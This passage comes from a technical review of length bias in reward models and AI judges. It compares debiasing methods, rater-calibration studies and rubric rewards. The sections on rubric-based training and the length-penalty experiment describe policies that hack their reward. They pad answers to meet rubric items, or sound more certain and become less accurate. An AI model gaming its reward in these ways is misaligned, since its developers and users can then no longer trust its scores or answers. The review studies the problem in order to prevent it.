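where $L$ is length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. It is lowest when the quality reward has no correlation with length and the length reward has a perfect one. A third loss keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only the quality reward.

With ODIN, the correlation between reward and length fell to −.03, and accuracy on new preference pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But on pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model got 39.3% right and ODIN got 45.4%, still worse than guessing. ODIN got 82.4% right when the longer answer had won.

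The correlation can be near zero despite such a gap because each batch pools responses to different prompts. Some of the gap may be legitimate, if the two answers are more often closely matched when the short one wins. Accuracy on each kind of pair tells a developer more than the correlation does.

ODIN assumes that quality and length are uncorrelated. If better answers tend to be longer, the quality head must lose some information about quality. Even so, GPT-4 scored policies trained on ODIN's reward higher than ordinary policies whose answers were the same length, except among the shortest answers. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies, although they had been instructed to value brevity.

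ODIN's loss also targets only a straight-line relationship between length and reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, first train an ordinary reward model and then train a small network to predict its rewards from length alone. The network can learn a curve of any shape. Training then alternates between the two, eight steps at a time. The network updates its curve, and the reward model learns to fit the preferences while keeping its rewards uncorrelated with the curve.

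In their data the reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A straight-line penalty would subtract too little from medium-length answers and too much from very long ones. Huang and colleagues also use a curve, but they correct finished scores and leave the reward model unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues trained two reward models in four ways on human preferences between chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage of new pairs each got right, according to which answer the raters preferred.

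| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Gemma 2 9B, longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The fitted curve brought the two accuracies closest together. Overall accuracy barely changed, so on these pairs the model mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Zhao and colleagues got better evidence by having each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and training a language model on them with DPO. With Qwen, the fitted curve cut the average answer from 254 tokens to 174 and raised the ordinary win rate from 61.7% to 67.3%. A judge biased toward long answers would have lowered that win rate, so the gain probably reflects better content. With Gemma, answers were 29% shorter and the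 win rate rose less, from 59.8% to 61.6%.

This method also assumes that quality has no relationship with length, which Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt.

### Teaching the model what a length limit means

Cai and colleagues began by replacing every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt" and having six reward models choose between the same pairs of answers. The models agreed with the raters 58–65% of the time, about as often as they had with the real prompts, and made the same choice as before in about nine pairs out of ten. The raters had preferred the longer answer in 60% of the pairs, so a model could do about this well by always choosing the longer one. But the same models did no better than chance at identifying which of two answers obeyed a requested word limit.

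Reward models trained on prompts with added word limits, where the preferred answer was whichever one complied, learned the limits quickly but became no better at judging content. Cai and colleagues therefore compare one answer under two prompts, a method they call the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, or Rc-BT.

Suppose the preferred answer to a question about vaccines has 150 words. Adding "in 100 words or less" to the question creates a prompt $x_1$ that the answer violates, so the answer should score lower with $x_1$ than with the original prompt $x$. Suppose the rejected answer has 80 words. It satisfies the same limit, so it should score higher with the limited prompt, $x_2$, than with the original. The loss is

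$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ balances the two parts. The text of the answer is identical on both sides of each comparison. Its length, style and facts therefore can't explain the label, and the model has to check the answer against the limit. Adding a limit to a prompt doesn't require another language model, as Cai and colleagues point out, though it roughly doubles the number of pairs.

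One rule ranks an 80-word answer higher when the question has a word limit than when the same question has none. This ranking is odd, but it balances the comparisons in which adding a limit makes an answer worse. Without it, the model could mark down any prompt that contained a limit. When the researchers trained with only one of the two comparisons, accuracy on word limits fell to between 33% and 46%.

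Cai and colleagues tested judgments of content by having GPT-4o rewrite answers so that each pair had one version in which the better answer was longer and one in which it was shorter. Ordinary reward models got 54–61% of these pairs right, ODIN 56–68%, and Rc-BT 70–73%. Rc-BT got 85–93% right on word limits. ODIN had done worse than ordinary training on one of the six models.

They also trained a small policy against the reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B. With Rc-BT, the policy beat its starting model in 49% of comparisons, compared with 45% with ODIN and 40% with ordinary training, and its answers were less than half as long as with ordinary training. These win rates are weaker evidence than the accuracy on rewritten pairs because the judge was instructed to favor concise answers.

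Rc-BT doesn't require length and quality to be unrelated, so it suits a construct statement in which the right length depends on the request. It assumes that a model that understands explicit length limits will stop rewarding length when no limit is given. The tests support this assumption for models of up to 8 billion parameters, but learning to obey "100 words or less" doesn't teach a model how long an answer should be when the user doesn't specify a length.

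### Borrowing answers from other prompts

The empty-prompt result suggests that pairing answers with the wrong questions could also expose a shortcut. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) distinguish two causes of a preference. One is how well an answer meets the request, which depends on the prompt. The other is what they call artifacts, such as length, bold type or a stock opening, which depend only on the answers. In ordinary preference data both answers address the prompt, so a reward model can learn from the artifacts without using the prompt.

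Their method takes each prompt with its own two answers and adds four more from two other randomly chosen prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than any borrowed answer, and any two borrowed answers as tied. This creates 14 new comparisons for each original one, eight with a winner and six ties.

If the longer answer wins 64% of the original comparisons, it should win only about half of the new ones, since the borrowed answers come from the same collection. Over all 15, the longer answer wins

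$$\frac{0.64 + 14\times 0.5}{15} \approx 51\%$$

of the time, counting ties as half. A model that knew only the lengths would have almost nothing to gain from them.

Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the added comparisons remove the causal effect of artifacts on the preference. A capable reward model can easily detect that an answer about tax law doesn't belong to a question about soup, and it can settle eight of the new comparisons by topic alone. In the original comparisons, where both answers are on topic, length still predicts the winner 64% of the time. The model could therefore learn to prefer on-topic answers and, when both are on topic, to prefer the longer one. The ties discourage a preference for length, but only when both answers are off topic.

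Reported accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the length-controlled win rate of a policy trained with DPO rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. These figures don't show which artifacts the model stopped using. Some training labels may also be wrong. An answer that fits many prompts, such as a polite refusal or a request for clarification, may suit the borrowed prompt as well as its original one, and the label would then be incorrect.

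### Writing pairs that differ in one respect

Counterfactual pairs address the case that RRM doesn't cover, in which both answers are on topic. Kim and colleagues (2026) create length-divergent pairs, which have similar content but different lengths, and content-divergent pairs, which have similar lengths but different content. The length-divergent pairs train a reward model not to reward length alone, while the content-divergent pairs train it to detect differences in content that length doesn't reveal. A model trained only on the length-divergent pairs could fit them by giving every response the same score.

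In Crome, a related method, a language model lists the qualities that should matter for each question, which Crome calls causal rubrics, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. Other pairs differ mainly in irrelevant features, and Crome labels them as ties. An advantage over methods that target length by name is that the developer doesn't have to list every irrelevant feature in advance. But if the rubric omits a quality that matters, the reward model may learn to ignore it along with the irrelevant features.

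Both methods depend on the rewriter changing only the intended feature, which the RATE experiments showed is hard to ensure. If a longer version contains a useful new fact and the two versions are labeled as equal, the reward model learns to give no credit for the fact. This mistake would distort an estimate in an audit, but in training data it changes the reward model itself. A developer can limit the damage by having people check a sample of the pairs against the construct statement before training.

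### Rescaling the reward during policy training

A developer may have to use a reward model that someone else trained. The simplest safeguard is then to subtract a penalty for length while training the policy, but the policy can earn that credit by writing less, whether or not the answer is any good. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. Their method, GR3, multiplies instead:

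$$\hat R = R \times \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}.$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length, and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of a group of answers the policy has just generated for the same prompt. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), reinforces answers that score above their group's average.

With the researchers' choice of $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one half as long keeps 86%. Halving an average-length answer therefore raises its reward by about 0.10 if the reward before the length adjustment is 0.9, but by only 0.01 if it is 0.1. Because the penalty compares lengths within a group, it doesn't lower the reward of every answer just because the prompt needs long ones, as a fixed word limit might.

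The reward must not be negative. A reward of −2 would become −1.50 for an answer of average length and −1.20 for one twice as long, so the policy would learn to pad its worst answers. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing each reward with that of a reference answer and converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1. They set $\alpha$ to the largest value that, in a short trial run, almost always keeps a top-scoring answer of average length at or above its group's average reward.

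They trained two Qwen3 models against a Skywork reward model. The table gives scores on two chat benchmarks, with average tokens in parentheses.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
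| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary training at least doubled the length of the answers, even though other Skywork models gave lower scores to wordy solutions in the audit on school mathematics. A scorer's behavior on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it on another. With GR3, Qwen3-8B gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard with answers of almost the same length. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain that gain, but a preference for certain formatting or tone could.

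The method also worked when a program checked the answers and the reward had no bias towards length. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 39.4% to 46.9% while using 39% fewer tokens. Ordinary GRPO reached 44.7% and used 11% fewer tokens.

GR3 assumes that among answers to the same prompt with equal rewards, the shorter one is better, so it can overcorrect when a much longer answer is worth having. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer twice the average length needs a reward 25% higher to match one of average length. Since rewards can't exceed 1, the longer answer can't match an average-length answer that has a reward above 0.80. A developer who expects some requests to need much more detail than the policy usually gives should choose a smaller $\alpha$.

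The reward model's other preferences also remain. Once extra words no longer increase the reward, a policy may use more lists or a more assured tone instead, and in one experiment a length penalty produced overconfident answers.

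## Changing the rubric, the raters and the task

A length penalty changes a score without improving the judgment behind it. Testing agencies have more often tried to improve the judgment by writing more detailed rubrics, training and monitoring raters, asking experts how much each trait should count, or setting clearer tasks. Developers can do the same with AI judges, but the agencies' results are a reason for caution.

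### Separate scores for separate traits

A single overall mark doesn't show what a rater responded to. In analytic scoring, raters mark traits such as organization and grammar separately, so a preference for length should at least not affect the marks for traits unrelated to length.

In *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008) had raters score six traits in 465 essays for each of two TOEFL questions. For most essays, one group of raters scored development and organization, and a different group scored vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics.

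All six trait scores rose with length. Word count correlated .88 with development and .60 to .67 with mechanics. The trait scores also correlated closely with each other, but much less after the researchers controlled for length.

| Pair of traits | Usually the same raters? | Question 1 | Length removed | Question 2 | Length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organization | Yes | .84 | .39 | .81 | .25 |
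| Development and vocabulary | No | .85 | .35 | .82 | .25 |
| Organization and grammar | No | .74 | .25 | .71 | .15 |
| Development and mechanics | No | .66 | .24 | .73 | .27 |
| Sentence variety and grammar | Yes | .88 | .67 | .89 | .69 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that length largely accounts for the high correlations. Another common explanation is halo, in which a rater's general impression of a text affects the score for every trait. Halo can't explain most of the overlap between content and language traits, because different raters usually scored the two. It may partly explain why sentence variety and grammar stayed so closely correlated.

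Better writers may also write more and score higher on every trait. Suppose that two trait scores and length each correlate .9 with writing ability and are otherwise unrelated. The traits then correlate .81, and controlling for length lowers this to .45, even though no rater responded to length. Writing ability could explain the actual figures for development and vocabulary on the first question in this way only if length correlated about .93 with ability. That seems too high, so raters probably did respond to length, but the correlations don't show how strongly.

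The separate scores were still useful because about 12% of the essays had an uneven profile. Some long essays with good ideas and weak mechanics got overall scores more than a standard deviation above average, which hid the weakness. Separate scores for a chatbot's answers could similarly reveal a dangerous error in a thorough, well-organized answer. Analytic scoring seems to protect better against construct underrepresentation than against the influence of length.

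Defining each score level precisely doesn't stop scores from rising with length either. Condor (2024), in *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features*, analyzed 7,065 short answers to 31 algebra questions, which subject experts had scored with rubrics about mathematical content. Scores were 0.01 points higher for each extra word, or half a point for 50 words, on scales from 0 to 3 or 4. Grammar mistakes were associated with lower scores, although the rubrics didn't cover grammar. Longer answers may have explained more of the mathematics, which Condor didn't measure separately. The relationship between length and score also varied between questions, and the estimated spread implies that it would be negative for about one question in five.

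### Training on short and long examples

Agencies usually train raters on sample essays for each score level. An agency that picks the samples at random may teach raters to use length as a cue to quality. In the pool from which Fleckenstein and colleagues drew their experimental essays, 75% of the low-scoring essays were short and 62% of the high-scoring ones were long. They cite Bejar's 2011 proposal to train raters on samples that vary in length at every score level.

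They cite no test of this proposal. Barkaoui (2010) and Attali (2016) found that experienced raters followed length slightly more than novices did, which is discouraging. But both studies compared raters by experience, not by the samples they had trained on, so Bejar's idea may still work. Training may even teach raters to value length. Fleckenstein and colleagues believe that the professional raters in their study had learned to treat length as a sign of quality in five-paragraph essays.

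If the experts who score the sample essays overrate long ones, new raters will learn the same preference from their scores. A safer pair of samples would be two versions of one essay, with the same content at different lengths.

Developers can put scored examples into an AI judge's prompt in the same way, with a short and a long response at each score level. This is much cheaper than retraining people, and developers can measure its effect by scoring the audit data with and without the examples.

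### Letting experts set the weights

Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007), in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, let writing experts decide how much each feature should count in e-rater. Eighth-graders wrote the essays for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US survey of student achievement. Two committees of five experts divided 100 points among five dimensions. Only committee 1 saw the program's usual weights before setting its own. The table gives the weights for the first of two essays and the correlations of the resulting scores with other measures.

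| | Usual weights | Committee 1 | Committee 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43 | 25 | 23 |
| Organization and development | 14 | 24 | 29 |
| Topical vocabulary | 6 | 19 | 40 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Length | 30 | 19 | 2 |
| Correlation with a human rating | .67 | .66 | .59 |
| Correlation with essay length | .81 | .87 | .73 |
| Correlation with performance on other NAEP essays | .49 | .49 | .44 |

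Regression on human scores set the usual weights, except that the 30 points for length were a common default.

Committee 2's weights reduced the program's agreement with human raters. The correlation fell from .67 to .59 on this essay and from .72 to .68 on the other, and the program gave exactly the same score as a human rater 6 to 14 percentage points less often. Some of this drop could be an improvement if the human raters gave too much credit for length. But their ratings correlated only .57 with length, less than the scores from any version of the program did. Committee 2's scores were also a little worse at predicting how students did on other essays, which different people had scored.

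Committee 1 cut the weight on length from 30 to 19, yet its scores correlated more strongly with length than before. Ben-Simon and Bennett attribute this to the extra weight on organization and development, which e-rater measured by counting the parts of an essay and the words in each part. Both committees had given this dimension 36 or 37 points before they learned how e-rater measured it. They then lowered the weight, but not by enough to offset the link with length.

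For each question, each committee of experts reviewed 60 responses that its version of the program had scored two to four points above or below the human rating. The experts saw both scores without knowing which was which, and chose one or gave their own. In three of the four samples, their decisions followed the human rating much more closely than the score from their own weights. Committee 2's decisions on the first essay correlated .80 with the human rating and .28 with the scores from its own weights. Some of the responses that the program had overrated only restated the question, which none of its features detected. A developer who lets experts weight the criteria for an AI judge should therefore first check what the judge rewards under each criterion.

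### Separating severity from quality

Testing agencies also monitor raters while they work. Some raters are stricter than others, and a student shouldn't get a lower mark for drawing a strict one. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's severity separately from the quality of the texts. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it as

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

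The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives text $n$ a score of $k$ instead of $k-1$ on criterion $i$. For a quality score, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the text, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\alpha_j$ the severity of the rater, and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of moving up from $k-1$ to $k$.

Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.3. A lenient judge has a severity of −0.5 and a strict one 0.5. The log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0 for the lenient judge and 0 for the strict one. If the score is either 3 or 4, the probability of a 4 is 73% with the lenient judge and 50% with the strict one.

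Now suppose that someone pads the answer until it is a standard deviation longer, and that the extra length adds 0.8 to each judge's log-odds of giving it a 4. The two probabilities of a 4 are now 86% and 69%. The gap between the judges is still 1.0 in log-odds, so the severity estimates don't change. The model accounts for the higher scores by giving the padded answer a quality of 1.8. Checking the model's fit doesn't reveal the problem, because the judges agree that the padded answer is better.

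Detecting this preference requires a term for length:

$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n + \lambda_j\ell_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $\ell_n$ is the length of the text and $\lambda_j$ is the credit that judge $j$ gives for it. The term is necessary but not sufficient. If every $\lambda_j$ rises by the same amount $c$ and every $\theta_n$ falls by $c\,\ell_n$, the predictions stay exactly the same. Ordinary ratings can therefore show that one judge likes length more than another, but not how much they all like it. To estimate the shared preference, the developer needs outside information about quality, as in a test for differential item functioning. One way is to include padded copies and require the model to give both versions of an answer the same $\theta$.

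Sachdeva and Boudol added terms of this kind to study how AI raters treat particular survey questions and comments about particular groups. Nine language models rated social media comments for hate speech, using a ten-question survey that earlier researchers had calibrated on human ratings. Models and people put the comments in much the same order (rank correlation .92), but the models seemed to need stronger evidence than people did to call a comment dehumanizing, violent or genocidal.

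The model's estimates also put the steps between the five answer options out of order on those three questions, so the options did not work as five increasing levels. Agreement on the violence question was still high, at .76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A panel of AI judges could likewise agree about helpfulness on a five-point scale without using the points as distinct levels. Merging some of the levels may help, as it did for the people who built the survey.

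### AI judges as raters

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the Rasch model to 12 AI judges in a preregistered audit, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. The plan reached a public archive only after data collection, so its date depends on the author's own records. Each judge scored each of 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest judge averaged 219 points below the most lenient, but their scores all correlated about equally well with the human scores, between .47 and .56. On English essays, the judges' average scores were 8 to 15 times as spread out as those of two trained human raters.

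A judge's severity matters when a score has to pass a threshold. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed with one strict judge. Adjusting the judge's average using 100 human-scored essays cut this share to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. A single adjustment can't fully correct severity that varies with essay quality. On two of four sets of English essays, the judges were stricter with good essays than with weak ones, and on another set they were more lenient with the good ones.

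A judge's severity can also change when the provider updates the model. Average scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, so a developer who switched judges partway through a project could mistake the drop for a decline in quality. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions would detect four of the study's five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

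When one judge compares two responses, its severity affects both equally and cancels out. A preference for length doesn't cancel, because the responses differ in length. A developer who uses one version of a judge only for comparisons can therefore ignore severity but still has to measure length bias. Sunkavalli's model has no length term, so it can't show a preference for length that all 12 judges share.

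The audit also tested for halo, where a judge who scores an essay higher than the model predicted on one trait does so on the others too. In the planned comparison, the average correlation between traits was .26 for the AI judges and .15 for trained human raters. But the AI judges had scored Brazilian essays, while the human raters had scored English ones on different traits. When both scored the same English essays on the same traits, the human raters showed more halo. On one set of essays, halo was .19 for the median AI judge and .36 and .47 for the two human raters. On another, it was .37 for the median AI judge and .53 and .59 for the human raters.

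Sunkavalli regards the question as open, and the second comparison may be unfair to the human raters. In a model without AI judges, their halo was only .00 to .26. The joint model had 11 AI judges and two human raters, so its estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflected the AI judges' shared view. A human rater who liked an essay more than the AI judges did would score it higher than predicted on every trait, which looks the same as halo.

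Having the judge score each trait in a separate call is a simple remedy that lowered the median halo of six inexpensive judges from .31 to .16. Five of the six improved. Separate calls prevent a judge's score for one trait from influencing its score for the next, but the judge still sees the same long response each time. In the TOEFL study, content and language scores overlapped even when different people gave them.

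AI judges and people also have trouble with different texts. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 AI judges. They called a summary hard to judge on a criterion if the ratings strayed unusually far from the model's predictions. Between three experts and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was .69 for estimates of quality but only .09 for measures of difficulty. In the full comparison, 75% of summaries were hard for the AI judges on consistency with the source article, against 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

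Developers should therefore check each criterion separately against human ratings, which might also reveal some length bias. If the judges favored length on only one criterion, long texts would score higher than predicted on that criterion. But if they favored it equally on all criteria, the model would count the extra credit as quality.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can also provide the reward for training a policy. For each prompt it lists items, such as naming three symptoms of a disease, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not. With positive weights $w_k$, the reward is

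$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets item $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in the formula rewards length, and Walsh and Ivan's scorer, which also builds its scores from rubric features, hardly responded to padding. But that scorer graded a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training can learn to add whatever the items ask for.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. In a medical run with a capable judge, the average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric items by what the judge has to check. The table gives each type's share of the weight and how often responses met items of that type.

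| What the item checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement is present | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of things is present | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A topic is present | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A safety disclaimer is present | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or format is present | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Factual errors are absent | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
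| Other unwanted content is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

"Is it present?" items carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share of them that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. "Is it absent?" items carried 8.6%, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the researchers compared responses to the same prompt at eight points in training, longer responses met more of the "present" items, but meeting "absent" items was almost unrelated to length. These correlations don't prove that the balance of items caused responses to get longer. Longer responses also contained more false claims. This was apparently because they made more claims of every kind, since the error rate did not rise as responses met more "present" items.

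Whether the trained model improved depends on how quality is defined. Three leading AI judges preferred its responses on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts, rating the trained model higher for completeness but lower for accuracy, relevance and especially conciseness, which fell from 5.7 to 2.8 on a seven-point scale. However, they had been instructed to rate conciseness and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.32. Those rubrics also put 76% of their weight on things that should be present, so the study doesn't show which responses patients would find more useful.

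A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, and to 2.8 times with the stronger one. Late in the GPT-4o-mini run, three leading judges unanimously rejected about 65% of the items the weaker judge had newly marked as met, compared with 15–21% for the stronger judge. In about a third of all such errors, an item had two requirements and the judge gave credit when only one was met.

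### Items that extra words can fail

Giving "absent" items more weight might not be enough to fix the problem. In the medical run, "present" items added about 13.4 percentage points to the reward ($0.902 \times 14.9$), and "absent" items took away about 0.2 ($0.086 \times 2.0$). If each kind had carried half the weight, the same changes in behavior would still have raised the reward by 6.5 points. A policy trained on those weights would have behaved differently, but the calculation suggests that the existing "absent" items barely penalized the extra text. Many of them checked for particular faults, such as invented eligibility criteria, that a response can avoid at any length.

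Rubric writers therefore need items that a response can fail by including unnecessary words. For a question about taking ibuprofen with paracetamol, they might revise a rubric as follows:

| First version | Problem | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Lists warnings | More warnings make it easier to meet | Gives the warnings that could change what this reader does, and no others |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | A stock sentence meets it | Identifies which readers should ask a pharmacist first |
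| Gives the maximum dose and explains the danger of exceeding it | The judge may accept half of it | Two items, each with half the weight |
| No item about padding | Extra text costs nothing | Contains nothing this reader could do without |

Mahmoud and colleagues listed targeted negative items as a next step but did not test them. The last item in the table also depends on the judge's idea of what the reader needs, so the developer should try it on concise and padded versions of the same answer before training.

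The developer can also change the task by stating a length limit. If a judge adds half a point per hundred words, answers of 100 and 500 words differ by two points because of length alone. If all answers must be between 150 and 200 words, that difference is at most a quarter of a point. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend that teachers tell students how long a text should be, but they cite no test of whether this makes grading fairer. The untimed psychology essays in Perelman's study had a word limit and showed almost no link between length and score, though they differed from timed exams in other ways too.

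In rubric-based training, a word limit would stop the policy from meeting more rubric items just by writing more, because covering one item would leave less room for the others. The limit has to suit the request, since one that works for a dosage question would cut short an explanation of a diagnosis. A program should count the words, because Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reward models are poor at checking a limit.

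## Testing a corrected score against people and models that optimize for it

Developers usually test a correction on responses written before the correction existed. When people or models optimize for the corrected score, their responses change, and the score can fail in ways that tests on the old responses could not detect. Testing agencies faced this problem long before reward models existed, because test takers have good reasons to learn what a scoring program rewards.

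### Essays written to fool e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues challenged writing specialists, linguists, and experts in testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers and e-rater then scored the essays. The readers were within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, but e-rater was within one point of the readers on only 65%, according to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English opposing machine scoring.

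Burstein and Chodorow had reported both rates at about 92% for essays from an ordinary exam. The exams differed, but the readers agreed with each other equally often in the two studies, so the essays probably caused e-rater's drop. Nobody was trying to fool the readers, though, so the comparison slightly favors them.

E-rater overrated essays more often than it underrated them. It gave the top score of 6 to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs, and to others that used key phrases from the question but agreed with it instead of analyzing it. Readers gave these essays very low scores. E-rater underrated essays with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions, which it could not recognize. Most test takers know less about scoring programs than these experts did, so 65% is a poor estimate of e-rater's accuracy in a real exam. Powers and colleagues concluded only that the program could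 fail if it were the sole scorer in a high-stakes test.

Ordinary test takers have a simpler method. They can memorize text that fits any question, which testing specialists call shell language. A sentence such as "This argument rests on several assumptions that deserve closer examination" suits almost any essay and makes it longer without adding any analysis. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used a program to detect shell language in more than 200,000 essays from the GRE, an admission test for graduate study. Two scoring experts' judgments confirmed that the program worked well. When raters rescored a selection of the essays, the researchers found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores, although the new scores were lower overall. However, comparing the two sets of scores would not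 reveal an effect if the new raters gave shell language as much credit as the original raters had.

E-rater may be easier to influence than people. *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, quotes Perelman on GRE essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored more than half a point higher than human raters did. According to Perelman, ETS researchers discussing this gap acknowledged that coaching can influence e-rater. The gap alone doesn't show that memorized text caused it.

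ETS responded to such weaknesses partly by flagging suspect essays. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions of e-rater detect repetitive essays and send them to human raters without a machine score. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman) describes a program that writes incoherent essays full of the features that scoring programs reward. Several scoring programs gave these essays high scores. In 2018, ETS researchers reported a flag for them too. Both flags came after someone had demonstrated the weakness, and neither would necessarily detect essays that exploit a different one.

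*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) examined a more general safeguard, the check-score model, for the GRE. Under this model, an essay gets another human reading if e-rater's score differs greatly from a human rater's. This can catch a new trick if the trick fools e-rater but not the human rater.

A score can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. ETS's *AI assisted writing implications for automated scoring* reports that e-rater gave AI-generated essays higher scores than human raters did. In student essays, good language had been a fair sign of good reasoning. It was a weaker sign in the AI-generated essays, which had polished language even when their ideas were limited.

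### A length penalty that made a model less accurate

Training a policy also creates a new source of responses. For *Reward Bias Substitution*, Max Lamparth, Daniel Fein and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted a penalty for length from the reward $R$:

$$R' = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, with different random seeds. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices. The models also output a probability that each TriviaQA answer was right. The last row of the table gives the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

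| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| More confident when right | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At the stronger setting, the models also became less accurate on TriviaQA, more confident, and worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Training without the penalty left all three measures about the same, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

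The researchers suggest that the reward model gives higher scores to confident answers and that the penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words, so the policy could gain reward by sounding certain. Other evidence makes this plausible, including the audit in which reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that began with a hedge. But the researchers did not check whether more confident answers from the trained models actually got higher rewards.

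The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 points at $\lambda=8$. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only four from higher confidence. TriviaQA answers need only a few words, so lack of space doesn't obviously explain the drop in accuracy.

The penalty may have been too strong. At $\lambda=8$, a hundred extra tokens lowered an answer's score by eight points, and on the Bradley–Terry scale an answer with an eight-point lead would win more than 99.9% of comparisons. At $\lambda=4$, the changes in accuracy and confidence could have been due to chance. The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of damage but not how often.

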